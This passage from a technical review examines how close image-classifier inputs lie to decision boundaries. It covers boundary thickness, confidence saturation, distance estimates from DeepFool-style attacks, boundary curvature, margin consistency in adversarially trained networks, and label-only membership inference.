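[ln((1 + β)/(1 − β)) − ln((1 + α)/(1 − α))] / ‖w‖

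With α = −0.8 and β = 0.8, which correspond to 90% confidence on each side, the thickness is again 4.39/‖w‖. Yang and colleagues mostly used α = 0 and β = 0.75, which covers one side of the boundary, from the tie to a two-class confidence of 87.5%, and gives a thickness of 1.95/‖w‖.

They measured this on CIFAR-10 for several families of networks. They drew each line from a training image to an adversarial example made from it, and averaged the results over 320 images. Networks trained with mixup had the thickest boundaries, followed by networks given ordinary training with weight decay, and then networks trained without weight decay. The boundaries also became thinner after epochs 100 and 150, when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was divided by ten.

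Robustness followed the same order. On images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, the mixup networks were the most accurate and those without weight decay were the least accurate. Among adversarially trained networks, those with thicker boundaries had a smaller drop in robust accuracy between training and test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that ensuring a thick boundary during training can improve robustness.

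This correlation doesn't prove that thickness itself makes a network more robust. In the linear case, a temperature of 2 doubles the thickness without changing the label of any corrupted image or adversarial example. Mixup and weight decay also change much else, including where the boundary lies, and any of those changes could explain the extra robustness. Thickness may still be useful for comparing networks trained in similar ways, if nobody has rescaled their logits after training.

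### Saturation

Outside the band, confidence barely changes with the input. With two classes, the output probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of logit margin. That rate is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.09 at 90% confidence and 0.0099 at 99%. At a margin of 10 it is about 0.000045, so an input can move a long way towards the boundary before the classifier's confidence visibly drops.

Rounding then removes the little variation that is left. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994. A two-class margin of 20 gives a confidence of about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to exactly 1, as does the confidence for any larger margin. The format stores small numbers much more finely, so it can still represent the runner-up's output of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and someone who receives both outputs without further rounding can calculate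 the margin. If a service rounds its scores to four decimal places, the confidence for any margin above about 9.9 appears as 1.0000.

Saturation can make a network look safer than it is. An attack that follows changes in the confidence may fail even when a boundary is close, because the confidence barely changes where p(1 − p) is near zero. Using the logits instead, or dividing them by a large temperature before computing the confidence, avoids this problem.

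With three or more classes, the outputs are not always most sensitive at the boundary. Panahi and colleagues analysed three equally common, evenly spaced Gaussian classes and found an exception where the third class's output is close to the two tied outputs. If the tied outputs are each between 0.333 and about 0.379, the outputs become more sensitive as an input moves straight off the boundary, because the leading output is rising towards 1/2. In a small trained network, sensitivity likewise had a local minimum where the tied outputs were 0.35 and a local maximum where they were 0.40.

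### Do hidden layers also stretch space near the boundary?

If the hidden layers spread inputs apart most near the boundary, the slope could be steeper there than elsewhere, and the band could be narrower than an estimate based on the average slope.

Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of stretching in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*. They calculated how much a hidden layer expanded or shrank the volume of a tiny patch of input space. In networks that learned to separate points on either side of a wavy line, the magnification had no clear relation to the task before training, but was largest near the boundary afterwards. In a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it was also largest near decision boundaries along straight lines between images of different classes, such as a horse and a frog, and the contrast was strongest in the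 last block of layers. There was no such expansion between correctly labelled images of the same class.

The pattern also appeared in a network trained without labels by a method called Barlow Twins, but not clearly with another such method, SimCLR. For the image networks, the evidence comes mainly from one- and two-dimensional slices of input space. The study came out in 2026 under a more cautious title, *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?*

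Panahi and colleagues proved that this stretching doesn't have to happen. For their two Gaussian clouds, the best logit under cross-entropy loss is αr, where r is the signed distance from the boundary, so its slope is the same everywhere. Under a squared-error loss with targets of −1 and 1, the best logit is tanh(αr/2), which is steepest at the boundary and levels off on both sides. Both logits give the same boundary, so the boundary alone doesn't determine where the logits change fastest.

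Hidden layers can also stretch space in ways that never affect the answer. Panahi and colleagues give an example with two hidden features. The first, tanh(x₁), alone determines the label and puts the boundary at x₁ = 0. The last layer doesn't use the second, tanh(2(x₁ − 1)). The hidden layer stretches inputs by a factor of 1.01 at the boundary and 2.04 at x₁ = 1, so a map of its expansion would peak near x₁ = 1, even though the stretch in the first feature falls from 1 to 0.42 over the same distance.

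They then tested a small network on two interlocking crescents of points, measuring expansion as the greatest stretch in any single direction. After ordinary training, 924 of 4,813 test points (19.2%) had more hidden expansion than the nearest point on the boundary. For the other 80.8%, expansion was at least as great at the boundary, which fits the tendency that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues observed. Extra training that penalised expansion away from the boundary reduced the exceptions to six, with almost no change in accuracy.

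## How close are ordinary inputs to the boundary?

Most images that an ordinary network labels correctly are very close to a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the nearest boundary researchers can find is typically at an l2 distance of about 0.1. A change of that length, spread evenly over an image, moves each colour value by about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. The network can still report 99% confidence in its label for an image this close to a boundary.

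### Estimating the distance

Since nobody can compute the input margin of a deep network exactly, researchers start from an estimate that calculus provides. Let m(x) be the logit margin between the predicted class and one rival at the input x. For a small change r,

m(x + r) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·r

where ∇m(x), the gradient, lists how fast the margin changes with each colour value. The right-hand side falls fastest when r points directly against the gradient, and it reaches zero when r has length

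m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖

A first-order estimate of an input's distance to the boundary is the logit margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient at that input. For example, a margin of 5 and a gradient of length 50 give a distance of 0.1. As with distances in feature space, the final estimate is the smallest one over all rival classes. The l-infinity version divides by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries instead.

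The estimate is exact for a linear classifier. In a deep network, the gradient changes between the input and the boundary, so the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose the margin along some line is (3 − x)² − 1 and the input is at x = 0. The margin there is 8 and falls at a rate of 6, so the estimated distance is 8/6 ≈ 1.33, which is too low because the boundary is at x = 2. If the margin is instead 4 − x² and the input is at x = 1, the estimate is 3/2 = 1.5, which is too high because the boundary is 1 away.

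*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reduced this error by repeating the calculation. The algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary with every rival class, moves to the nearest estimated boundary, calculates new gradients there, and continues until the label changes. In the first example, it would move to 1.33, 1.87 and 1.99, approaching 2. It then lengthens the total change by 2% to push the image across the boundary. On the networks tested, the algorithm usually needed fewer than three steps. The average change's l2 length was 2.3% and 3.0% of the image's for two CIFAR-10 networks, and only 0.27% and 0.19% for two ImageNet networks.

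### Why attacks give only upper bounds

If an attack alters an image so that the classifier gives it a different label, a boundary must cross the straight line between the two versions. The distance between them is therefore an upper limit on the original image's distance to the nearest boundary, but a much closer boundary could lie in a direction the attack never tried. Only a certificate, a proof that no change within a given distance alters the label, can rule that out, and certificates for ordinary deep networks usually cover distances too small to be useful.

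DeepFool's distance estimates are well above the true distances. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) point out that the shortest change that gives an image a new label must end on the boundary and meet it at a right angle. DeepFool stops at the first image with a new label, which may be well past the boundary. Its change also often meets the boundary at the wrong angle. The cosine of the angle between the change and the perpendicular to the boundary, which should be 1, was 0.89 for a small network called LeNet and 0.14 for an 18-layer ResNet.

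Their method runs DeepFool until the label changes, keeps only the part of the change that is perpendicular to the boundary there, and repeats from the new point. The median distances fell sharply:

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary WideResNet | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 1.36 | 0.80 |

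Five other attacks found medians between 0.10 and 0.13 for the same CIFAR-10 network. This agreement suggests 0.09 is close to the true median, but SuperDeepFool's cosine was only 0.80 on this type of network, so shorter changes probably exist. The choice of attack also affects comparisons between networks. The boundaries of the adversarially trained ImageNet network are 4.4 times as far away as those of the ordinary one when measured with DeepFool, and 8.9 times as far when measured with SuperDeepFool.

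### Many directions around the same image

Paiton and colleagues asked how many directions lead to a nearby boundary, besides the direction of the nearest boundary point. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks labelled correctly, ten from each class. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version.

For each image, they searched for the shortest change that altered the label while keeping every colour value in its valid range. They then repeated the search to find up to 50 such changes in total, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each search is approximate, so these distances are also upper bounds.

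The paper lists accuracy after changes of fixed lengths along the first ten directions. Each figure matches the network's full test accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 images that kept their label. Dividing by the full accuracy therefore gives the number of images whose label changed:

| l2 length of change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
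|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, the median distance to the nearest boundary is therefore between 0.1 and 0.25, and probably near the lower end. The median distance along the tenth direction is in the same range. Adversarial training increased the median distance to between 0.5 and 1 for the nearest boundary, and to between 1 and 2 along the tenth direction.

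Finding 50 directions at right angles to one another that all reach a boundary means that the boundaries bend, that the search missed the exact shortest directions, or both. If the boundary were a single flat surface and the first direction pointed straight at it, no direction at right angles to the first would reach it. With ten classes, flat boundaries would give an image's region at most nine sides, which could account for at most nine of the 50.

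The researchers also looked for the boundary between the directions they had found, searching along 100 random directions in the space that the first n directions span. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly with n, mostly over the first few dimensions. For one image and the ordinary network, the average distance over random directions in the 50-dimensional space was 0.093. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much farther away between two of the original directions than along either of them.

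These averages leave out boundary points with colour values outside the valid range, which excluded up to 60% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. Points outside the range tend to be farther away, so typical distances are probably somewhat larger than the averages. Even so, Paiton and colleagues have good evidence against the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

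The two ordinary networks had similar distances to the boundary despite their different sizes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, boundaries were farther away, but a change of length 2 along the first direction still reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 1.77%. For more than 95% of the MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. The CIFAR-10 results come from one training run per network, but five runs on MNIST differed less from each other than individual images did.

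### How much the boundary bends

The curvature of a line at a point is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the line there, so a straight line has zero curvature. A surface can bend differently in different directions. Its principal curvatures measure the bending along a set of perpendicular directions, including those where it bends most and least. A boundary in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. Paiton and colleagues count a curvature as positive where the boundary curves around the image and negative where it curves away.

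Curvature was measured for 50 of the images, in ten directions each. Every boundary point had curvatures of both signs. In the ordinary network, the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. The boundary bent more in the directions the attack found than in random directions. It also bent more between an image and its adversarial example than between two test images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary in both places.

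Earlier curvature figures may need checking. Paiton and colleagues tested several published formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature is 1 divided by the radius. On a ten-dimensional sphere with a radius of 10, the correct value is 0.1. Their own formula was accurate to within rounding error, but one from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli was off by about 150,000 on average. They acknowledge that the thesis formula may have given correct results in the setting where Moosavi-Dezfooli used it.

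A different measurement supports the finding about adversarial training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues took the rate at which a network's gradient changes in the direction where it changes most, and divided it by the gradient's length. The average was 74 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 1.7 for one they had trained on SuperDeepFool's adversarial examples. At a rate of 74, the gradient could change by its own length within a distance of about 0.014, well before the image reaches a boundary 0.09 away. This is one reason a single first-order estimate can be so far off for an ordinary network.

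Adversarial training also changed which classes were nearby. In the ResNet-50, inputs from eight of the ten classes, all but birds and ships, had a wider mix of classes across their nearby boundaries. In the WideResNet, the mix widened for only six.

### High confidence a tiny change away from a boundary

With two classes, 99% confidence means a logit margin of 4.6. If the boundary is 0.1 away, the margin has to fall by an average of 46 per unit of distance. Ordinary networks can easily change that fast, since the ResNet that Brau and colleagues measured averaged about 146.

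The steepness comes from adding up many small effects. If all 3,072 colour values matter equally and the gradient has length 46, the margin changes by 0.83 per unit of each colour value, where one unit is the full range from black to full brightness. Changing one value by 0.0018, about half a step, shifts the margin by 0.0015. If every value changes by that amount in whichever direction lowers the margin, the shifts add up to 4.6 and the image reaches the boundary.

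Now suppose a coin toss decides the direction of each change. Most of the shifts cancel out, leaving a typical total of about 0.0015 × √3,072, or 0.083. The confidence stays between about 98.9% and 99.1%, although the change to the image has the same length as before.

The same cancellation makes boundaries look distant in random directions. If a flat boundary is at a distance ρ, a path at an angle θ to the perpendicular reaches it after a distance of ρ/cos θ. In d dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√d, so the distance is typically about √d times ρ. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved this square-root rule for linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a boundary 0.1 away in the nearest direction would be about 5.5 away in a typical random direction. Noise of that size is heavy, changing each colour value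 by about 25 steps out of 255. The distance varies widely between random directions, because some are almost parallel to the boundary.

An attacker can change the label using only some of the input directions. Fawzi and colleagues found that the shortest label-changing step within a random m-dimensional subspace is about √(d/m) times ρ. With 1% of the dimensions, or about 31 for CIFAR-10, the boundary is only about ten times as far away as it is in the full space.

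Fawzi and colleagues' theorem extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. For one random direction and a boundary 0.1 away at its nearest point, the radius of curvature must be at least 1,500 everywhere on the boundary. The longest diagonal of CIFAR-10's input space is only about 55, so real networks almost certainly don't meet this condition. Yet they report that their estimates closely matched the distances in deep networks, so the rule seems to hold even where the proof doesn't apply. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, likewise notes that boundaries appear far from the image in most random two-dimensional slices.

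### What happens during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) observed that the boundary moved closer to the training images as deep networks trained. They trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and used DeepFool to measure the distance to the boundary after each epoch for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Their result differs from the theory for linear classifiers, which suggests that long training pushes the boundary away from the nearest training examples.

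Before training, boundaries were very close to the images. The average distance from an image to the boundary rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. It was still falling late in training, when accuracy barely changed. Training images were no farther from the boundary than test images.

Mickisch and colleagues could not confirm an explanation for the decline in average distance to the boundary. Overfitting seemed unlikely because test error was falling over much of the same period. A lack of capacity also seemed unlikely, because the same network designs gave different results under adversarial training, which replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples. The decline was then much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, and on MNIST the average distance rose slightly.

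Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance from it kept shrinking under both kinds of training. The researchers suggest that minimising the loss pulls the boundary towards these images. Once the boundary passes an image, the image is classified correctly but lies just inside its new region. This can explain part of the overall decline in distance, though distances also fell more generally among correctly classified images.

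DeepFool's overestimates could distort these trends if the size of the overestimates changed during training. This risk is probably modest, since DeepFool's directions were fairly accurate for small networks like these. Mickisch and colleagues left their detailed CIFAR-10 results to a later version, so the evidence they present comes from simple greyscale images.

Burfitt and colleagues estimated how much boundary surface lies near the training images. They sampled 100,000 random points around the images, ran a one-step attack from each, and measured the share that had a boundary within a tiny distance. When that distance is small enough, a 1939 formula by Hermann Weyl implies that the share is roughly proportional to the area of the boundary. They repeated the process around boundary points between images of different classes.

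The attack measures l-infinity distance, while Weyl's formula uses l2. For a flat boundary with a random orientation, the l2 distance is about 0.8√d times the l-infinity distance, or 44 times for CIFAR-10. Burfitt and colleagues print the factor as 0.8, which can't be right because the l2 distance is never smaller than the l-infinity distance. However, a constant factor doesn't affect their comparisons.

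Researchers compared networks trained with different rates of dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training. In convolutional networks, the decision boundary's surface area near the training images was smallest at or just below the most accurate dropout rate. Its area between the classes generally grew as dropout increased. A smaller area was therefore associated with better accuracy only when measured near the training images.

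In fully connected networks, the link between accuracy and the size of the surface between classes was inconsistent. On MNIST, accuracy peaked at a dropout rate of around 0.1 with both training methods, but as dropout increased, the surface shrank under gradient descent and grew under Adam. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was highest where the surface was largest. On CIFAR-10, the results were noisy, and three peaks in accuracy matched three dips in the size of the surface.

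### Why are boundaries so close?

According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly in high-dimensional spaces. The sum of 3,072 small shifts above illustrates their argument, and DeepFool's success within a few linear steps supports it.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that attacks with many small steps work better than single-step attacks, which suggests that curvature matters too. Adversarial training is a bigger problem for the linearity explanation, because it makes a network's boundaries flatter and its gradients steadier, yet moves the boundaries farther from the inputs. Near-linearity therefore can't be harmful in itself. The boundary is close when the slope is steep relative to the logit margin.

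The boundary tilting hypothesis, which Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016, starts from the idea that real images occupy only a thin sheet of the input space. Suppose that one class sits at the point (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), so the second coordinate never varies. The boundary x₁ = 0 is at a distance of 1 from both points. The tilted boundary x₁ + 10x₂ = 0 is only about 0.1 from each. Both boundaries classify the two points correctly, so training for accuracy alone does not favor the more distant one.

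Tilting would fit Mickisch and colleagues' finding that boundaries moved closer to the images as accuracy improved. But it explains only adversarial examples that lie off the sheet, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites a 2019 study by Stutz and colleagues that also found some on it. Paiton and colleagues mention the tilting hypothesis but don't test it.

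Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the fragile directions are useful. According to *Ignition Phase* (2025), they think networks rely on patterns that predict the label well but that people can't see or make sense of, and a tiny change can reverse such a pattern. Their view would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy somewhat, since the network has to give up some helpful patterns. Paiton and colleagues also noticed that fooling their adversarially trained network seemed to take more meaningful changes, such as adding wheel-like shapes to boats that it then mislabelled as cars. Measuring distances and curvatures can't settle the matter, though, because it doesn't show whether a pattern helps to predict the label on new images.

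High-dimensional geometry might make it hard for any classifier to keep its boundary far from most inputs. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies within 0.035 of any given equator, so a flat boundary through the centre would be close to almost every point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general result that even a small set of errors can be close to many points, but cautions that real data may look more like a structured sheet than a uniform sphere.

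The measurements partly support this explanation. SuperDeepFool's median distance was 0.09 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although ImageNet networks usually take 150,528 numbers as input, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10 networks. If the change is spread evenly, each colour value changes only a seventh as much on ImageNet. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also found evidence that vulnerability grows with dimension, but it found that real data and networks violate key assumptions of the existing theories.

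Dimension also can't explain why two networks with the same inputs have such different boundaries. Adversarial training moved the median boundary in Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 at least twice as far away, although each image still had 3,072 numbers. Boundaries farther from the images are therefore possible, and the difficulty may be finding them. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems for which a robust classifier exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from statistical averages of the data can find it.

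## Does confidence measure distance to the boundary?

Confidence can rank inputs by their distance to the boundary only if the logit margin changes at a similar rate around each input. A linear classifier with two classes meets this condition exactly. Many adversarially trained image classifiers come close, though some clearly don't. The evidence for ordinarily trained networks is weaker.

If an input moves to the boundary, its confidence must end at one half or below. This doesn't imply that the less confident of two inputs is nearer to the boundary.

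In a two-class classifier, a less confident image can be farther from the decision boundary, where confidence is one half. Suppose image A has 99% confidence, which means a logit margin of 4.60, and image B has 80% confidence, which means a margin of 1.39. Along the shortest path to the boundary, A's margin falls by an average of 46 per unit of distance, while B's falls by only 4.6. A is therefore 0.10 from the boundary and B is 0.30 away, three times as far.

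An input's distance to the decision boundary is its logit margin divided by the average slope along the shortest path there. Ranking two inputs by confidence can therefore put their distances in the wrong order only when their slopes differ by a larger factor than their margins. A's margin is 3.3 times B's, but its slope is ten times as steep, so A is nearer the boundary despite its higher confidence. If no slope in a network were more than twice any other, an image with 99% confidence (margin 4.60) would have to be farther from the boundary than one with 90% (margin 2.20), but it could still be nearer than one with 95% (margin 2.94).

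A Lipschitz bound doesn't solve this problem, because it limits only how steep the slope can be. Guaranteeing which of two inputs is farther from the boundary would also require a minimum slope close to the maximum.

With more than two classes, the logit margin is a better candidate than confidence for ranking inputs by distance to the boundary, because it doesn't saturate or depend on how the remaining classes share the leftover probability.

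### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if its logit margins put all inputs in the same order as their input margins. For any two inputs x₁ and x₂,

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

where d_in is the input margin and d_out is the logit margin. The two margins don't have to be proportional. A network in which the distance grew as the square of the logit margin would still be margin-consistent.

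An input is vulnerable at a distance ε if a decision boundary lies within ε of it. They proved that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, there is a cutoff λ on the logit margin that separates vulnerable inputs from the rest without error.

To prove this, first suppose the network is margin-consistent. The logit margin of the vulnerable input farthest from the boundary then works as the cutoff, because every other vulnerable input has an equal or smaller logit margin and every safe input has a larger one. Now suppose two inputs are in the wrong order, like images A and B, whose logit margins are 4.60 and 1.39. At ε = 0.2, A is vulnerable and B is not, but any cutoff high enough to catch A also catches B, so no cutoff separates them.

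Real networks are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers measured their consistency with Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is the share of pairs that both margins put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means the margins agree on 87.5% of pairs, and a correlation of zero means they agree on half.

The main test covered 19 networks for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, all adversarially trained. For each of the 10,000 test images, the researchers used an attack called FAB to search for the nearest boundary point under the l-infinity norm. These distances are upper bounds, but the researchers checked them against a stronger set of attacks. The two methods' estimates of accuracy under attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255, differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

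They then used the logit margin to pick out images that were vulnerable at 8/255. In the results below, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable image has a smaller logit margin than a randomly chosen safe one. The last column gives the share of safe images wrongly flagged when the cutoff catches 95% of the vulnerable ones.

| Networks | Rank correlation | AUROC | Safe images flagged |
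|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 19 for CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 13% to 33% |
| All 13 for CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 12% to 30% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Ding and colleagues' method | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10, trained by Xu and colleagues' method | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |

(The paper's text gives the highest correlation as 0.86.) Smaller tests gave similar results. Ten CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist l2 changes had correlations of 0.66 to 0.80, and five ImageNet networks had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78.

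Where the ranking is reliable, it saves a lot of computation. The researchers attacked only 500 random images to find a logit margin cutoff, then used it to estimate each network's accuracy under attack on all 10,000. The estimates were accurate except for the two networks with low correlations. In a consistent network, a small logit margin suggests that the label is easy to change, but it doesn't show that the label is wrong.

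Each network needs its own cutoff. For two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the logit margin cutoffs needed to catch 95% of vulnerable images were 1.20 and 11.04. With ten classes, a margin of 1.20 means a confidence of at most 77%, and a margin of 11.04 means at least 99.98%. An image with 99% confidence would pass as safe in the first network and count as vulnerable in the second.

### Why two networks failed

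The two exceptions were not unusually vulnerable to attack. One of them, the network trained by Xu and colleagues' method, kept 63.9% accuracy under attack, the third highest of the 19 networks. Ngnawé and colleagues found no link between a network's robustness and its margin consistency.

Unequal weights in the last layer don't explain the failures either. Replacing the logit margin with the exact distance to the boundary in feature space raised the two correlations only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. The mismatch must therefore arise mostly in the earlier layers, which turn distances between images into distances between features.

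Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when those layers preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in the directions that lead straight to the boundary. This is another way of requiring similar slopes. As evidence, though not proof, they found that in the consistent networks they examined, images far from the boundary in pixel space also tended to be far from their adversarial examples in feature space.

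Both training methods try to enlarge input margins directly, which might have disturbed the relationship. But a network trained with Ding and colleagues' method for the l2 norm had a correlation of 0.66, so the method alone doesn't rule out consistency.

The two networks' features still contained useful information about distance. The researchers trained a small extra network to predict an image's distance from the boundary, using the features and estimated distances of 5,000 images. Its predictions correlated with the input margins at 0.57 and 0.62. This method requires attacking thousands of images first, and even with it, both networks were less reliable than the other 30.

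### Networks without adversarial training

Ordinary networks are a harder case, partly because nearly all their images are vulnerable, as Paiton and colleagues' measurements showed. At a typical test distance, there are almost no safe images to separate from the vulnerable ones. The images' distances to the boundary are also close together, so small measurement errors can easily change their order.

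The slope is also less predictable in an ordinary network than in an adversarially trained one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that the ordinary network's gradient changed much faster. Two images with the same logit margin can therefore have very different average slopes on the way to the boundary.

Long training might remove the information about distance to the boundary. When training continues well after a network has fitted every training example, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. If the collapse were complete, all images in a class would have the same logit margin, whatever their distances to the boundary in pixel space. Ngnawé and colleagues note that real networks do not collapse completely, and suggest that the small remaining differences between features hold the information about distance.

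Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured a related property, how often a network's label stays the same when an image is changed slightly. They used six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, slightly higher brightness, slightly higher contrast, faint noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their main tests used convolutional networks and vision transformers with ordinary ImageNet training and a new last layer for each of four datasets.

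Images with larger logit margins kept their labels more often. The Spearman rank correlation between margin and stability ranged from 0.40 to 0.68 and averaged 0.55. When the researchers controlled for confidence, the average fell to 0.07, so the logit margin added little information about stability beyond the confidence score.

The size of the margin mattered because the six changes moved the logits of low-margin and high-margin images about equally far, and a smaller movement was enough to change a low-margin image's label. In the convolutional networks, the correlation between the margin and how far the logits moved was −0.02.

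An image can keep its label under mild changes and still be close to the boundary. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an l2 length of about 0.55, several times the typical distance to the nearest boundary in an ordinary network, but it changed only 6.1% of labels in the convolutional networks because random noise rarely points towards the boundary. The direction of a change can matter more than its length. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images half as far as the brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of labels, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

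Kalita and Singh also used the margin to build a guarantee that these six changes would not alter an image's label. A label can change only if the logits move by a Euclidean length of at least the margin divided by √2. Without using the correct labels, they measured how far the logits moved for 1,000 calibration images, then set a cutoff so that there was at most a 5% chance of certifying an image whose label then changed. In practice, this happened to at most 0.3% of images in any run. However, the cutoff was often too strict for the guarantee to be useful. The guarantee covered 63.5% of images for transformers on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, but only 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It also assumes that new images resemble the calibration images.

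The evidence on transformers is limited. Ngnawé and colleagues tested only a few, all adversarially trained, and found correlations from 0.63 on ImageNet to 0.81 on CIFAR-100. Kalita and Singh tested more transformers but didn't measure distance to the boundary. Neither study covers text classifiers. Text changes by whole characters or words, so a similar test would need a different measure of distance.

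### Using distance in place of a hidden score

Privacy researchers have also tested the link between distance and confidence. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, for example, knowing that someone's record was in the data reveals that they had cancer. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so a simple attack is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model's confidence is above a threshold.

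Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how to infer whether an input was in the training data when the model returns only a label. Their attack uses HopSkipJump, the label-only method by Chen and colleagues, to estimate the input's distance from the boundary. It classifies the input as a member if the distance is above a threshold, which the attacker chooses by testing on a similar model. If the model mislabels the input, the attack sets the distance to zero and classifies the input as a non-member.

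For a linear classifier with two classes, confidence and distance to the boundary determine each other, because the slope is the same for every input. Choquette-Choo and colleagues proposed that a similar relationship holds in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, their distance attack did at least as well as an attack that used the full list of confidence scores. It also worked almost as well against MemGuard, a defence that distorts the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. Hiding or distorting the scores therefore doesn't remove this information from the model, because an attacker can still get it from the boundary.

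Equal success at this task doesn't show that distance and confidence rank images in the same order. Training on an image could raise the classifier's confidence on it and move the boundary away from it, but the two effects could be largest for different images. A direct test would compare the two measurements image by image, as Ngnawé and colleagues did for adversarially trained networks.

The models in these experiments were also heavily overfitted. They were trained on between 100 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and all the attacks were weaker with larger training sets. This may explain why Mickisch and colleagues, who used simple greyscale images, found training images no farther from the boundary than test images.

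### How much of the success came from distance?

*Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (Xu and Tan, 2023) found that the usual evaluation overstated what distance contributes. An overfitted model labels nearly all its training images correctly, so most of its mistakes are on images from outside the training set. An attacker can therefore guess membership without measuring any distances, by calling every mislabelled image a non-member and every other image a member. If a model is right on 100% of its training images and 70% of others, this rule is correct 65% of the time on an equal mix of the two. The distance attack includes the same rule, because it gives mislabelled images a distance of zero.

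When Xu and Tan tested the attack only on correctly labelled images, its AUROC for separating members from non-members fell for all six models. It dropped from 0.822 to 0.727 for a CIFAR-10 model trained on 5,000 images, and from 0.698 to 0.629 for one trained on 50,000. Distance alone still did better than chance (0.5).

The attack rarely identified members with much certainty. When the threshold was set so that 1% of non-members were wrongly flagged as members, it found between 0.2% and 2.8% of members, compared with 1% for random guessing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most 0.4% of members. The 0.4% figure is rough because each test had only about 500 non-members, so a rate of 0.1% allowed no false positives.

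Poor distance estimates were part of the problem. HopSkipJump starts from a random input with a different label, and the boundary it reaches depends on that starting point. Xu and Tan repeated the search from one image of each other class and kept the shortest distance. For 93 of 200 images, the standard search's estimate differed from this distance by more than 10%.

Better estimates barely helped, though, raising the AUROC on correctly labelled images from 0.629 to 0.638 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.672 to 0.681 on CIFAR-100. The larger problem was that some images are far from the boundary whether or not the model trained on them. Xu and Tan therefore subtracted from each image's distance the average distance for copies of it shifted by one pixel. With the better estimates, this raised the AUROC to 0.715 on CIFAR-10 and 0.723 on CIFAR-100. Attacks based on confidence need a similar correction,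 because easy images also get high confidence when they aren't in the training data.

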